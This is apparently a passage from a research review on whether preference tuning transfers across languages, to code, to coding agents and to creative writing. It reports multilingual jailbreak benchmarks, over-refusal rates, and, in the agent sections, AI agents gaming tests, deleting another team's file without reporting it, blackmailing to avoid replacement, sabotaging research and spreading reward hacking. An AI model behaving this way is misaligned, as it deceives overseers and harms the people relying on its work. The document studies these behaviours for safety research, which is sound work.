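Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Who Bridges Safety?* by tracing chains of neurons that become active when a model refuses. Languages that shared more of these chains with English tended to have fewer unsafe answers. The researchers also compared training methods on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests translated into other languages. DPO reduced Llama 3.1 8B's unsafe answers from 52% to 16% in Korean and from 50% to 23% in Bengali, but left them at about 37% in Swahili. For Gemma 2 9B, DPO lowered the average unsafe-answer rate across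 five languages only from 12.3% to 11.5%. Training aimed at the refusal chains lowered that average to 2.3% while changing under 1% of the model's parameters.

### Has the gap closed in the newest models?

When MultiJail first appeared, models were much less safe in low-resource languages than in English. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, repeated the test with 13 mostly newer models. Overall, 24.5% of answers were unsafe in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, compared with 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. The difference was not statistically significant, but the average hides large differences between models:

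| Model | Unsafe rate in low-resource languages minus rate in high-resource ones, in points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | −0.5 |

The gap between English and other languages has almost disappeared for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and is small for Google's. It was also within 2 points for the other large open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2. It remains wide in some smaller models of the kind researchers usually tune.

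This is good news for users, but it provides little evidence about whether English training transfers. The companies may have trained their models to refuse in many languages, possibly using MultiJail's published requests or similar ones. The result also may not hold for languages such as Kamba, which have much less text than Swahili, Bengali and Javanese. A model could also have a high unsafe rate in every language.

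### Language and national setting

Most multilingual safety tests translate an English request and change nothing else, so a Korean version may still ask about an American agency or a city in Texas. *ROK-FORTRESS*, by Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, varies the language and the setting separately. It has 1,235 tasks concerning national security and public safety. For 670 of them, experts wrote four versions, pairing English or Korean with an American or a Korean setting. Adapting the people, places and institutions to the setting is called transcreation. The other 565 tasks mention nothing specific to a country, so only their language changes.

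Lee and colleagues gave these tasks to 14 models and scored the harmful content of the answers from 0 to 100. Switching from English to Korean lowered the harm score by about 10 points on average, although they had expected Korean to weaken the safeguards. Moving the setting from the United States to Korea lowered it by about another 4 points. The effect of Korean on some models depended on the setting, so a result from translated American scenarios may not hold for Korean ones.

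However, the prompt writers had refined the original wording against American models until it got round their safeguards, and some of that effect may have been lost in translation. So the researchers also tried short, direct versions of the same requests. On average, the models complied with 9.6% of these, and the difference between the languages almost vanished. But the five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google complied 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean, while the five general-purpose open models complied 6 points more often. The open models had looked safer in Korean only because the elaborate prompts worked less well in that language.

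Part of the closed models' advantage may come from a general tendency to refuse more requests in Korean. Each task has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, and the models refused these more often in Korean, in some cases about twice as often. But over-refusal does not explain the whole effect, because 12 of the 14 models still gave significantly less harmful information in Korean when Lee and colleagues counted only the elaborate prompts that a model answered.

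Korean is also far from a low-resource language, so these results may not apply to Hausa. They may not even hold for other kinds of harm in Korean. Lee and colleagues cite another benchmark, CAGE, in which prompts adapted to Korea produced more harmful answers than direct translations did.

### Training in many languages

If English training protects some languages poorly, developers can add safety data in those languages, but this can make the model refuse harmless requests. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, address this problem by building harmful and harmless requests from the same sentence. For example, "How do I make ___ at home?" is dangerous if the blank contains an explosive and harmless if it contains yoghurt. A language model translates the sentence and fills in the blank, sometimes with people or organisations from the local culture. Because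 the two requests are otherwise almost identical, a model cannot tell them apart by phrasing alone.

They first used this material to test existing models in 60 languages. A model's results in English did not reliably predict its results in other languages. Olmo 3.1 32B gave no harmful answers to the original 200 English requests, but did so for 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama 3.3 70B's rate fell from 13% in English to 5.3% after translation. GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of translated requests but refused 31.8% of the harmless ones. Qwen3.5 27B had the same 0.4% rate and refused just 3.5% of the harmless requests, so a model can rarely give harmful answers without refusing many harmless requests.

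Requests with local details were often less likely to get a harmful answer than plain translations, but they exposed different failures. When the researchers kept the wording fixed and changed only the details, fewer than half of the harmful behaviours seen with at least one version appeared with both. A test made only of translations would therefore miss many of the failures that local details expose.

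They then trained several small open models on data in 44 languages, first with supervised tuning on refusals and helpful answers and then with DPO. The table shows results on held-out requests in 60 languages.

| Model | Harmful answers: before | After supervised tuning | After DPO | Harmless requests refused: before | After supervised tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
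| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 23.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |

The two Swiss Apertus models became safer and less prone to over-refusal. Olmo became much safer but ended up refusing about one harmless request in five. DPO reduced the over-refusal that remained after supervised tuning in all four models, and it further reduced harmful answers in three of them. Preference tuning did better here than in the experiment on translated HH-RLHF, where reinforcement learning made the supervised model less safe.

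The improvements were nearly as large in languages absent from the training data. Safety training can therefore carry over to new languages when it covers many others, much as Dang and colleagues' five-language training did for general answers. But the training also lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama's score fell from 84% to 68.5%, and the other models in the table lost 7 to 12 points.

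The over-refusal figures are probably too high, because some of the refusals counted as mistakes may have been reasonable. Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts who between them spoke 11 of the languages to check a sample of the requests. The experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because the request still seemed dangerous to them.

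## Does tuning on conversations carry over to writing code?

Tuning on conversations can help a model that is already able to program, probably by making it better at following instructions. But results on conversations are a poor guide to which tuning method will work on code. Ordinary chat training has also failed to make models behave well when they work on their own with tools, as coding agents do.

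Unlike conversation, code can be checked by running it. A test can give a sorting function a list and check the result without relying on a labeller's taste. But a program can pass every test and still be slow, hard to read or open to attack. Tests are not always practical either. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* that many snippets are incomplete, and that running others may require particular hardware or exact software versions. Developers then have to rely on people or judge models, much as they do for conversation.

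### Models that could already program

In an early study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues found that tuning on ordinary conversations improved the programming of models already trained on Python. They tested the models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that a computer scores by running the answers. They presume that the tuning made the models better at following instructions in general.

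Their other experiments give this explanation some support. On a range of language tests, RLHF improved models with 13 and 52 billion parameters when the prompt contained no worked examples, but made no difference when it did. Worked examples show a model what kind of answer the user wants, so if tuning helps only when they are missing, it has probably made the model better at interpreting requests without adding much knowledge. Something similar could happen with code, where a model may be able to reverse a list but fail to follow the instruction to do so. One could check by sorting the failed programs into those that solve the wrong problem and those that attempt the right problem but contain a bug. If the explanation is right, conversational tuning should mainly reduce the first kind.

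The experiment is weaker evidence about models that have not learned to program, since everyday conversations are unlikely to teach them how. Bai and colleagues' small models also got worse on many other tests after RLHF, so a gain in a large code model may not appear in the small ones that most researchers can afford to tune.

### Comparing methods on HH-RLHF and on code

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO and PPO on HH-RLHF and on two collections of competitive programming problems, APPS and CodeContests.

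The model tuned on HH-RLHF was Llama 2 7B. A reward model not used in training scored its answers, and GPT-4 compared them with the chosen answers in the dataset. For code, the tuned models were versions of Code Llama, a model family specialised in programming, and all the feedback came from test cases. PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. The experiment therefore compares the methods on two kinds of task, but it does not show whether training on conversations improves code.

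The researchers also tried iterated DPO, in which the model writes new answers, a reward model or tests label them, and training continues on the resulting pairs. The code results in the table are for the largest model, which has 34 billion parameters.

| Method | HH-RLHF: average reward | HH-RLHF: wins and losses against chosen answers | APPS: easiest problems solved | CodeContests: problems solved |
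|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | 0.532 | not reported | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.611 | 55% and 24% | not tested | 0.0% |
| Iterated DPO | 0.678 | 55% and 27% | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 57% and 22% | 44.4% | 22.4% |

The code scores allow several attempts. On APPS, a problem counts as solved if any of five programs passes. A model that was right 10% of the time on every problem would therefore score

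$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

For each CodeContests problem, the model wrote 1,000 programs, ran them on the tests in the problem description, and submitted ten for the hidden tests.

PPO came first on every measure in the table, on both HH-RLHF and code. Both forms of DPO improved on supervised tuning in conversation but made the model worse at programming contests. On HH-RLHF, DPO and PPO had similar win rates against the chosen answers, at 55% and 57%. When GPT-4 compared their answers directly, it preferred PPO's 42% of the time and DPO's 30%. That is a clearer lead, but it would not have led a reader to expect DPO's score of zero on code.

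Xu and colleagues explain DPO's weakness with a small example. Suppose that a model can give three answers: a correct program, an incorrect one and gibberish. It starts by writing each program half the time and never writes gibberish. The training data contain a single pair, which prefers the correct program to the incorrect one. If the tuned policy gives them probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

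$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This loss reaches its minimum of zero when $b = 0$ and $a$ is above zero, however small. A policy that writes the correct program 10% of the time and gibberish 90% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that is always correct. PPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model rules this out, because the starting model in this example gives gibberish zero probability. Real models give almost any text some small probability, so the protection is weaker in practice, but a policy would still incur a large penalty for drifting that far.

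The CodeContests result fits this account. The DPO-tuned model wrote many meaningless snippets after learning from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset, which may have looked quite unlike its own. In a separate experiment on safety data, DPO did better when the researchers reduced this mismatch. The share of safe answers rose from 55.4% to 71.8% when the model was first trained on safe answers from the dataset, and to 99.9% with repeated rounds of iterated DPO. But mismatch cannot be the whole explanation, because iterated DPO trains on the model's own programs and still did worse than supervised tuning on both code collections. A score of exactly zero also suggests that the training run broke down, which other settings might have prevented.

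PPO was also sensitive to its settings, though this hardly showed on HH-RLHF. Xu and colleagues started with a basic version that trained on batches of 64 examples. They then rescaled the signal that shows whether an answer did better or worse than expected, used much larger batches, and let the reference model slowly follow the policy. On HH-RLHF, these changes raised the average reward only from 0.706 to 0.718, and the basic version already achieved 94% of the total gain over supervised tuning. On the easiest APPS problems, the basic version solved just 18.0%, less than half as many as the supervised model, while the improved version solved 44.4%. Someone developing the method on HH-RLHF alone would have had little reason to make the changes that mattered most for code.

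The effect of basic PPO also depended on the number of attempts. With ten attempts at each CodeContests problem, it raised the success rate from 0.9% to 4.3%, but with 1,000 attempts it lowered the rate from 12.0% to 7.7%. One possible explanation is that tuning concentrated the policy on fewer solutions, as Kirk and colleagues found for summaries. The model would then write its most common solutions more often, which helps when it has few attempts, but would be less likely to write the unusual solution that a hard problem needs. Improved PPO did better than supervised tuning with both ten attempts (6.8%) and 1,000 (21.4%).

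Even improved PPO did not help every model. The 7-billion-parameter Code Llama solved slightly fewer APPS problems after PPO than after supervised tuning, at all three levels of difficulty. In the 34-billion-parameter model, PPO raised the success rate on the hardest problems from 3.9% to 9.1%. A small model may write correct solutions to hard problems so rarely that it almost never receives a reward to learn from. The tests gave nearly perfect feedback in both cases, so more accurate feedback would not have solved this.

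### Reward models as judges of code

Where there are no tests, preference tuning for code depends on whether a reward model can recognise a good program. Lambert and colleagues' RewardBench results suggest that some can. The benchmark's reasoning score gives equal weight to mathematics and to code pairs from HumanEvalPack. The top-ranked classifier, ArmoRM, scored 97.3%, so it must have been right on at least 94.6% of the code pairs, even if it made no mistakes in mathematics.

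Among the ten highest-ranked models on RewardBench, accuracy on chat did not predict accuracy on reasoning. All ten scored between 96.6% and 99.4% on ordinary chat pairs, but their reasoning scores ranged from 73.9% to 97.3%. The model with the best chat score got 86.4% on reasoning. The reasoning scores cover mathematics as well as code, but they show that two reward models can judge chat almost equally well and still differ widely on tasks with checkable answers.

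CodePrefBench, which Liu and colleagues built, is harder and covers more of what developers care about. Each of its 1,364 tasks consists of a request and two programs, and the judge has to pick the better one by a stated criterion:

- For correctness (660 tasks), extensive tests establish which program works.
- For efficiency (352), the better program uses fewer processor instructions.
- For security (207), an automatic analyser finds a vulnerability in only one of the two.
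- For developers' overall preference (145), three programmers choose the answer that they would use.

Eighteen developers also judged the tasks that have objective answers, with three developers on each task. Each judgement took 7.8 minutes on average, so labelling code is slow. The table compares the developers' majority vote with the judgements of several chat models, counting ties as half right.

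| Judge | Correctness | Efficiency | Security | Developers' preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers | 84.9% | 74.9% | 59.7% | not applicable |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.9% | 78.3% | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 65.8% | 81.2% | 99.5% | 71.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.8% | 79.9% | 98.1% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.5% | 71.9% | 90.3% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on code pairs | 58.2% | 75.0% | 98.6% | 69.0% |

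These models date from 2024, and models have since become far better at programming, so current judges would probably score higher. The contrast between the columns is more informative than the scores themselves. The developers were much better than the models at spotting the correct program, partly because they could run the programs, whereas the models only read them. The wrong programs were also written by language models and the correct ones by people. Judge models tend to favour text like their own, which may have led them to choose the wrong program.

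On security, the developers scored badly because they called 73.9% of the pairs equally secure. When they did choose, they were right about 87% of the time. Most evidently could not see the vulnerability, so a preference dataset built from their choices would contain little information about security. The models' near-perfect scores may overstate how well they detect vulnerabilities, because GPT-4o wrote the repaired version of each vulnerable program and a judge could also do well by recognising its style.

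Developers often had no shared preference. Liu and colleagues began with 309 tasks for the overall-preference category and kept the 145 pairs on which the three developers' choices did not conflict. On those pairs, the best judge model agreed with the developers only 71.7% of the time. Some programs were better in one respect and worse in another, so more than one choice was reasonable.

Habits that a model learns from conversation may do harm when it works with code. People usually like a clear explanation in conversation, but explanations in code appear as comments, which don't affect what the program does. Liu and colleagues removed comments from most of their tests. When they put the comments back, the accuracy of one specially trained judge on correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1%, and that of another from 59.5% to 53.3%. Training on commented code did not reliably fix this. When they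 trained and tested both judges with comments, the first fell to 52.1% and the second rose to 60.5%, but the second became much worse at judging security.

The same two judges were also less accurate on security when the researchers left the criterion out of the prompt. One fell from 95.2% to 82.6% and the other from 91.8% to 73.9%. An ordinary reward model trained on conversations isn't given a criterion either, and the one score it gives each answer has to cover correctness, speed, security and everything else.

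Training on preference pairs made from code helps, and these pairs can be made without labellers. Liu and colleagues took about 20,000 pairs from the histories of software projects, where a programmer's improved version of some code can serve as the chosen answer and the old version as the rejected one. They made about 41,000 more by having a large model criticise and rewrite a smaller model's programs. Training on these pairs raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on every criterion, although it was still right on only 58.2% of the correctness pairs. Where tests exist, running the programs is a much safer way to build training pairs than comparing their text, which is what CM-Align did for code prompts in several languages.

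### Good conduct in coding agents

Many developers now use models as agents that edit files, run commands and work through tasks with little supervision. An agent can program well and still behave badly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software components. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. It would have passed a test that checked only for free space.

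Training can encourage such behaviour when the reward depends on an automatic check. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that pursues what it believes its grader rewards, which may differ from what the designers intended. It compares this to a medical classifier that learns to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of looking for signs of the disease. A coding agent could similarly learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, for example by editing the tests or writing a program that hard-codes the expected answers.

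Cheating also makes skill harder to measure, because an agent can score well by looking up the solution. NIST, the US standards institute, reviewed records of agents taking benchmarks and found some that had solved tasks with information they were not meant to have. One of its examples is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs from real software projects.

### Which chat training carries over to agents?

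Anthropic's experience suggests that ordinary chat training is not enough to prevent a model from behaving badly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that when the company trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its data for making the model helpful, honest and harmless was standard chat-based RLHF, with no tool use. That had been sufficient for models that people mainly talked to, but Claude sometimes seriously misbehaved in fictional tests where it could act on its own. In one test, it learned from emails that it was about to be replaced and that the employee responsible was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail.

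The researchers then looked for training data whose effects would carry over to these tests. Most of their experiments used supervised tuning on example conversations, which was quicker to repeat than reinforcement learning. The table shows how often, on average, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Sizes are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

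| Extra training | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with the AI explaining its ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats in which an AI advises a user on an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice chats are the strongest evidence here that training on conversation can carry over. They involved no tools, and the user faced the dilemma, not the AI. Yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. The resulting model also did better than the others on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, as the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised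 each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for it.

Chats that explained why an action was wrong changed how the model used tools, whereas large numbers of examples showing only the right action had little effect. The conversational format was therefore probably not what limited the earlier training. HH-RLHF contains few explanations of why a request is wrong.

Anthropic's preference model did not carry over well either. Kutasov and colleagues used its scores to select good examples of resisting temptation, but this worked even less well than selecting them with a judge model, which had lowered misbehaviour only to 15%. They believe the preference model was poor at recognising appropriate behaviour in these situations. Reward models trained on conversation can therefore be unreliable for scoring an agent's conduct as well as its code.

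A simple change to the training prompts also helped somewhat. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to existing chat exercises with harmful requests, leaving the requests unchanged. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the agentic tests improved faster than with the plain chat exercises.

None of this shows that chat training stops agents from cheating on code. The tests involved ethical dilemmas, and Kutasov and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases of frontier models sabotaging code while acting as autonomous agents.

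### How often do current agents cheat?

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security startup, measures cheating directly. Its 25 scenarios cover ordinary tasks, some of them in software. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary that the agent should respect, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The results for some of the 20 models tested, including figures reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), differ enormously:

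| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the small differences at the top of the table may not mean much, but the gap between the top and the bottom is too large to dismiss. A low rate is clearly achievable, but the table doesn't show how developers achieved it, because they train their models on different mixtures of conversations, code and agent tasks. Gray Swan also tests whether people can trick models into helping with chemical weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra helped in 1.4% of attempts, GPT-6.2 Sol in 2.3% and Gemini 4 Neon in 5.7%, the same order as for cheating. Three models from two companies are too few to show that models that behave well in one setting also tend to behave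 well in the other.

An agent's conduct also depends on what it sees other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, and 34% among those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected.

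The cheating carried over to new tasks. On a fresh problem with no teammates' work to look at, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Cheating learned during training may also lead to more serious misbehaviour, as it did in Anthropic research from August 2026 cited by InternetUA. A benchmark that scores only the finished program would miss such cheating and could reward it.

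## Does preference tuning carry over to creative writing?

Reward models trained on general preferences are poor at predicting which of two competent stories or poems people will like more. Reward models trained on people's choices between stories do better, and tuning with one of them produced stories that human readers preferred. But preference tuning can also make a model's writing less varied, so that ten requests for a story produce much the same story, even if each one is better than before.

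The creative writing gains in the *CroCo* experiments look encouraging, but judge models measured them, so the results are only as reliable as those models' judgements of writing quality.

### Can reward models recognise good writing?

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark for testing whether preference tuning carries over to creative writing. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese preference pairs in eight genres, including poetry, fiction, advertising and functional documents. One request is for a poem about a grandmother's old refrigerator, which no longer cools and now serves as a cupboard.

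Twenty language models each wrote five texts per request. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the texts for bad grammar, factual mistakes or ignoring the request. Trained annotators then scored texts from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means creative enough to publish. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least a point. With the obvious errors removed, a reward model has to rank the texts by originality, style and emotional effect.

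Four classifiers averaged 52.7% and fourteen judge models averaged 53.9%, little better than guessing. Ying and colleagues contrast this with 81.8% for generative reward models. They conclude that current methods mainly teach reward models to detect errors, and that judging style may require the written reasoning that generative models produce. Their detailed results support the first conclusion better than the second:

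| Reward model | Kind | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath 7B | Classifier | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | Classifier | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | Classifier | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork Gemma 2 27B | Classifier | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1 Qwen2.5 7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

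The 81.8% is one model's score in one language. The other two generative models score between 50% and 63%, and the average for all three over both languages is 64.6%. The generative models therefore lead the classifiers by about 12 points on average, not the 29 that Ying and colleagues report. RM-Mistral, a classifier, matches the 14-billion-parameter generative model in English. The two smaller generative models both write out their reasoning, but their English scores differ by 25 points, so their base models or training data probably matter more than the reasoning.

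The classifier results also have problems. AceMath is a reward model for mathematics, so its failure with poems is no surprise. It also has the same English score as Skywork Gemma in seven of the eight genres. Two unrelated models would hardly ever match like that, so one of the rows is probably a copying error. The claim that a 27-billion-parameter classifier does no better than smaller ones rests partly on these scores. Leaving out both models raises the classifiers' average only to 55.8%, so the main finding holds. However, RM-Mistral's 62.6% is well above chance, since 1,200 pairs give a margin of error of about 3 points.

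Ying and colleagues also found that accuracy varied widely between genres, and they infer that the models rely on shallow habits specific to each genre. Much of this variation may be noise. The reward models' scores on Chinese poetry include 18.2%, 27.3%, 54.5%, 63.6% and 81.8%, which equal 2/11, 3/11, 6/11, 7/11 and 9/11. Nearly all the other scores in that column are also multiples of 1/11, which suggests that the genre has only 11 pairs. With 11 pairs, the standard error is about 15 percentage points, so two equally good models could easily score 36% and 64%. According to the paper, each of 51 finer categories, including poetry, has at least 20 pairs in each language, but that would require 1,020 Chinese pairs and there are only 600.

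The low scores on English scriptwriting are harder to dismiss. The category seems to have 23 pairs, and 13 of the 14 judge models scored below 50% on them, with an average of 32%. All the models judged the same pairs, so a few odd pairs could have lowered every score. The models may also share a taste in dialogue that differs from the annotators'.

Ying and colleagues describe the two texts in each pair as matched for length, but the chosen English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for much of the gap, as the medians are 962 and 792, but a reward model could still do better by favouring longer texts. The English labels also reflect the taste of only four annotators.

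### Training on choices between stories

The weak results could mean that taste in fiction is unpredictable, or only that these reward models had learned from the wrong examples. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on better examples from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and readers vote for those they like. Each training pair has two stories for the same prompt, and the one with more votes counts as the chosen one.

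Votes depend on more than quality, so the researchers filtered the pairs. They kept only pairs in which the more popular story appeared later, because older stories had longer to collect votes. Every story needed at least 10 votes, and the two totals had to differ by at least 25%. In 65% of the remaining pairs the more popular story was also the longer one, so they removed pairs until length no longer gave an advantage. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from later.

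Among judges not trained on the Reddit pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, agreeing with the votes 73% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B agreed 58% of the time. Two reward models trained on the pairs, a classifier and a generative model that gave its verdict without an explanation, both reached 78%. Filtering mattered more than the amount of data. Looser filtering rules produced training sets of up to a million pairs, but the small classifiers trained on them levelled off at 65 to 70%.

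So a classifier can learn to judge stories, even though the general-purpose ones did badly on WritingPreferenceBench. Part of the 78% must come from learning what this forum likes, since the training and test pairs both come from it. When Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs, they noticed that the winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a clever punchline, but the editors of a literary magazine might prefer different stories.

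The reward model did less well on stories written by language models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowdworkers compared the stories that the reward model scored highest and lowest. They chose the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. The best and worst of 64 stories ought to be easy to tell apart, so 57% is a modest result. This weakness matters for tuning because a policy learns from scores on its own stories, not on those of Reddit users.

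Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, went on to tune a model. Professional screenwriters first chose between two continuations of the same story in more than 4,000 cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the same pairs and explained its choices. The researchers kept an explanation only when Gemini agreed with the screenwriter in both orders of presentation. Only about 1,400 pairs passed, roughly a third, whereas random guessing would pass a quarter. The researchers trained a generative reward model on these explanations, then used reinforcement learning to train it on the remaining pairs and on further pairs on which several language models agreed.

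On 500 new pairs, this reward model matched the screenwriters' choices 68.3% of the time. The table sets that beside the other tests:

| Test | Source of the choices | Best untrained judge | Classifier trained on stories | Generative model trained on stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingPreferenceBench, English | Four trained annotators | 68.7% | not tested | not tested |
| LitBench | Reddit votes | 73% | 78% | 78% |
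| Li and colleagues' test | Professional screenwriters | 62.0% | 54.1% | 68.3% |

The results conflict on whether written reasoning improves a model's judgments. Fein and colleagues found that training the generative model to explain its verdict before giving it lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%. In the screenwriters' test, the model that reasoned beat a classifier of the same size by 14 points. The amount of data may explain the difference. Fein and colleagues had about ten times as many human choices, which may have been enough for a reward model to learn from the choices alone. Explanations may help when examples are scarce. Neither study tested this directly.

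Li and colleagues next used their reward model to tune a 72-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on a large amount of fiction. Human evaluators compared the tuned model's stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts. The tuned model won 72.4% of comparisons with the supervised starting model and lost 17.5%, and the rest were ties. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it won 59.1% and lost 25.4%. It also won 62.7% of comparisons with a version tuned in the same way but with the classifier as reward model.

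This is good evidence that preference tuning can work for fiction, even with a reward model that misranks nearly a third of pairs. But the preferences came from people reading fiction, so it does not show that preferences from English conversation would also work for fiction. Evaluators who compare two stories at a time also cannot tell whether a model's stories are becoming more alike.

### Why tuning can narrow what a model writes

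A slight taste for the familiar among raters could be enough. The probability that a starting model gives to a text is a rough measure of how familiar it sounds, because the model has learned from an enormous amount of writing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, therefore write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer and $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' typicality bias, their preference for familiar text. (A further noise term depends only on the prompt and cancels.) Penalised reinforcement learning multiplies the starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The exponential of the second term is itself a power of the starting probability, so the ideal tuned policy becomes

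$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If $\alpha$ is zero, tuning doesn't change the odds between two equally good texts. If $\alpha$ is positive, tuning raises those odds to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$. Suppose a story has two equally good continuations, which the starting model writes with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and $\alpha/\beta = 4$. The odds of 1.5 to 1 become $1.5^5$, or about 7.6 to 1, and the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12.

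The change is even greater with more alternatives. If one continuation starts at 19% and nine others at 9% each, the first ends up with 82%. This affects fiction especially, because a request for a story has many equally good answers, whereas for a sum with one right answer, real differences in quality mostly determine the result.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured the probability that two large untuned models assigned to each answer. People tended to rate the more probable answer as more helpful. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in probability went from one standard deviation below average to one above. The estimates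 of $\alpha$ were 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with the other.

These estimates need rescaling before they can be used in the formula, because *Verbalized Sampling* measures the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For an answer of 200 tokens, 0.57 per token corresponds to an $\alpha$ of only about 0.003. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent would be about 1.03, compared with 5 in the example.

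A small exponent can still matter, because long texts differ greatly in total probability. If the tokens of one story are on average 10% more probable than those of another, the bias multiplies the odds of the more probable story by about 1.7 when $\beta = 0.1$, and by about 230 when $\beta = 0.01$. How serious the bias is therefore depends on the strength of the penalty.

The evidence also comes from ratings of helpfulness, and readers of fiction may value familiarity more or less than those raters do. A second check, on four preference datasets, found that untuned models gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52 to 62% of pairs. The check did not control for quality, so this result may partly reflect good answers being more probable than bad ones.

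### How a small majority becomes near-certainty

Variety can disappear even if raters have no taste for the familiar. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider raters who disagree. If a share $p$ of them prefers answer 1 to answer 2, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a difference in score of $\log(p/(1-p))$. The ideal tuned policy then has the odds

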